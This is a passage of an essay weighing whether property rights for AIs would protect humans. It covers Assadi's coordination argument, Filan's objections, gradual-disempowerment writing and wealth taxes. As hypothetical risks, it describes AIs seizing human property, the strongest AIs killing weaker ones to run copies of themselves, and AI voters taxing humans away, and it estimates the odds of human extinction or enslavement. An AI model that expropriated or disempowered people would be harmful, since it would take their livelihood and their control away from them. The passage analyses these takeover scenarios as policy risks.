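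Assadi differs from Salib and Goldstein over whether the case depends on AIs wanting human labour. Salib and Goldstein think humans could have something to sell even if AIs did every job better. For example, an AI that earns £1,000 an hour designing drugs would rather pay a human £15 an hour to inspect its cooling pipes than spend an hour on them itself. The AI would have no such reason to hire the human if it could run another copy of itself for less than £15 an hour. Assadi's argument allows for humans who never work and live entirely off rents and shares.

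He also thinks that wages would encourage companies to make AIs trustworthy, because a company could recover its costs only if the AI chose to hand over part of its pay. Filan objected that a company able to build an AI that willingly gave up its wages could probably build one that did whatever it was told, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied that later AIs might drift away from the values of the first ones. He also suggested that the law could entitle makers to a fixed share of what their AIs earn, much like letting a company recover the cost of making a digital mind.

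### Cutting out the unproductive

Texans can easily imagine themselves in the position of Alaskans, but Filan doubted that AIs would imagine themselves in the position of humans. By 2100, say, AIs might do all the useful work while humans live off old investments. The AIs could then agree that only those who work may own things, and no working AI would have reason to fear for its own property or to invest less.

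Assadi's best reply is that AIs will go out of date too. A system that is useful today may have no useful work in ten years, but it will still have the property it has accumulated. It would then be in the same position as the humans, so it has reason to oppose a rule that lets workers take from the idle.

Some AIs might be so capable that they never expected their own property to be seized. Assadi thought that even they might hesitate to seize human property, because weaker AIs could respond by going on strike or demanding higher wages. Suppose weaker AIs produce 400 of the economy's 1,000 units of annual output, and human property yields 20. A seizure would destroy more than it transferred if it made the weaker AIs cut their output by more than 5 per cent. But Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the hardware, an option human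 conquerors don't have. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck their computers first, and that small, cheap models would probably still be the best choice for repetitive work.

These replies require AIs to care about the precedent they set, and human behaviour is not encouraging here. Filan thought that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they often expect AIs to surpass us and sparing pigs might set a useful example. Assadi replied that few people have thought about the matter this way so far, and that pigs do not take part in any system of mutual restraint. He did say he might consider becoming vegetarian again.

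A single breach could also set off others. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to expropriate somebody, and that the norm against expropriation would be hard to restore once anyone had broken it. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Assadi agreed this was worrying, but said the other AIs would have a reason to stop the first offender.

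Assadi also conceded that taking part of what a weaker group owns can be rational. Before the removals, Thomas Jefferson had planned to pressure tribes into giving up most of their land in return for ploughs and training in modern farming. Assadi thought this made economic sense, though he did not call it just. His argument therefore gives humans much better reason to expect that AIs would not take everything they own than that AIs would not take half. He guessed that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be around 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

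### Taking property by vote

If AIs could vote and outnumbered us, they might be able to take human wealth legally, by amending the constitution and imposing a 100 per cent tax on everything humans own. Salib and Goldstein leave votes out of their proposal because they think political rights are probably unnecessary for peace. That would protect human owners, but if the AIs were digital minds, humans would be taxing and governing them without giving them a say. Making copies share a vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, would be easier to justify and would at least stop anyone from manufacturing a majority by copying AIs.

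Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, which would give AI voters their own reasons to be careful with wealth taxes. If they owned 95 per cent of all wealth, they would pay 95 per cent of any general wealth tax. A tax on human owners alone would raise much less, and every other minority would see that it could be taxed next. But legislators can target a group without naming it. If humans owned most of the land and AIs owned most of the computers, a very high land tax would fall mainly on humans, and it might not alarm anyone else because land taxes are so common.

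Some supporters of giving AIs a stake in the legal system compare humans to pensioners. Workers pay taxes to support old people they have never met, mainly because becoming an outlaw or moving abroad would be worse, though they might reconsider if the tax rate were 99 per cent. AIs might similarly support humans as long as we did not ask for nearly everything they produced. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because pensioners can vote and most workers expect to be old one day.

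### Wealth without influence

Even if humans keep their property, it may not give them much influence. The blog essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments. Yet within a century or two the aristocrats had become a minor force, even in countries where nobody seized their estates.

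According to the essay, growth came mostly from new kinds of capital, and landowners found it hard to know which to buy. Spreading their money across existing businesses would not have solved this, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money. Landowners also could not charge a factory owner everything his site was worth to him, because he knew much more than they did about what the factory would earn. Investors in new companies usually had less control over them than the managers did. The essay predicts that these problems will be worse for humans who invest in businesses run by AIs that are faster and better informed than the investors.

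Fast growth can greatly reduce the original owners' share of wealth, even if existing owners capture most of the new wealth. Suppose each round of growth creates far more wealth than existed before it, existing owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth, and newcomers who capture the rest count as existing owners in the next round. After 100 rounds, the original owners have about 37 per cent of everything. If existing owners capture only half of the new wealth, which is closer to the historical record according to the essay, the original owners have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

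However, a small share of a large economy can still be a fortune. If the economy grows a thousandfold and the human share falls to 1 per cent, humans own ten times as much as they do now. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that nearly everyone might live in great abundance. One commenter on the essay at LessWrong agreed that humans would probably lose power but denied that this had to be bad if it happened peacefully. Assadi can accept most of this, because he wants to stop AIs from killing or robbing us and doesn't claim that property will keep us in charge.

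Property needs someone to enforce it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people losing influence as machines outcompete them in nearly every role, including paid work and decision-making. If AIs came to do most of the work of courts, police forces and tax offices, human owners would depend on them to uphold human titles. Without influence over the state, even wealthy people can only hope that the convention of property continues to suit those who have that influence.

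*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* recommends preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. Assadi, Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the legal rights they need to trade and support themselves. If governments could enforce a ban on such populations everywhere, it would protect human influence better than property rights for AIs. But Salib and Goldstein doubt that a ban on dangerous systems is politically or practically feasible, and their proposal is for a world where such systems exist anyway.

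### Prudence and fairness

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers some of these worries by arguing that humans will still own capital after wages disappear and that it will bring in a large income, but it expects only a small fraction of humans to own this capital. Another comment on the LessWrong copy of the 2024 essay says that only 7 per cent of American income tax returns include rental income, and that most of the people who receive it could not live on it. Secure property rights are worth very little to someone who owns almost nothing and can no longer sell her labour.

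The argument from coordination gives people a reason to respect holdings regardless of who has them or how they got them. Bentham used similar reasoning to protect Russian landlords, and in the hawk-dove game even those who rarely gain from the rule do best to follow it. So AIs could have good reason to respect the title of a billionaire whose share is unfair, as could humans to respect that of an AI that had cornered the market in medicines. Stability would make an unfair distribution last longer if existing fortunes became permanent, as the argument discussed by Astral Codex Ten suggests they might.

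People can have secure property without freezing its distribution. The American government taxes Alaskans every year without alarming Texans, who pay the same taxes under the same rules. Assadi himself notes that property is extremely secure in the Nordic countries, where taxes are high. West Germany's 1952 levy went further, but it applied to owners generally and let them pay over decades, and the country still prospered. A seizure frightens other owners when it comes without warning or singles out people who cannot resist it, because it suggests that anyone could be next.

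If Parliament took half of the worker's £52,000 in savings next week to buy computers for digital minds, every other saver, human or digital, would have reason to worry. Parliament could instead announce a tax on all large incomes, human and digital, starting in three years, to fund a minimum that every human and digital mind could live on. The argument from coordination would give the worker little reason to object to that tax.
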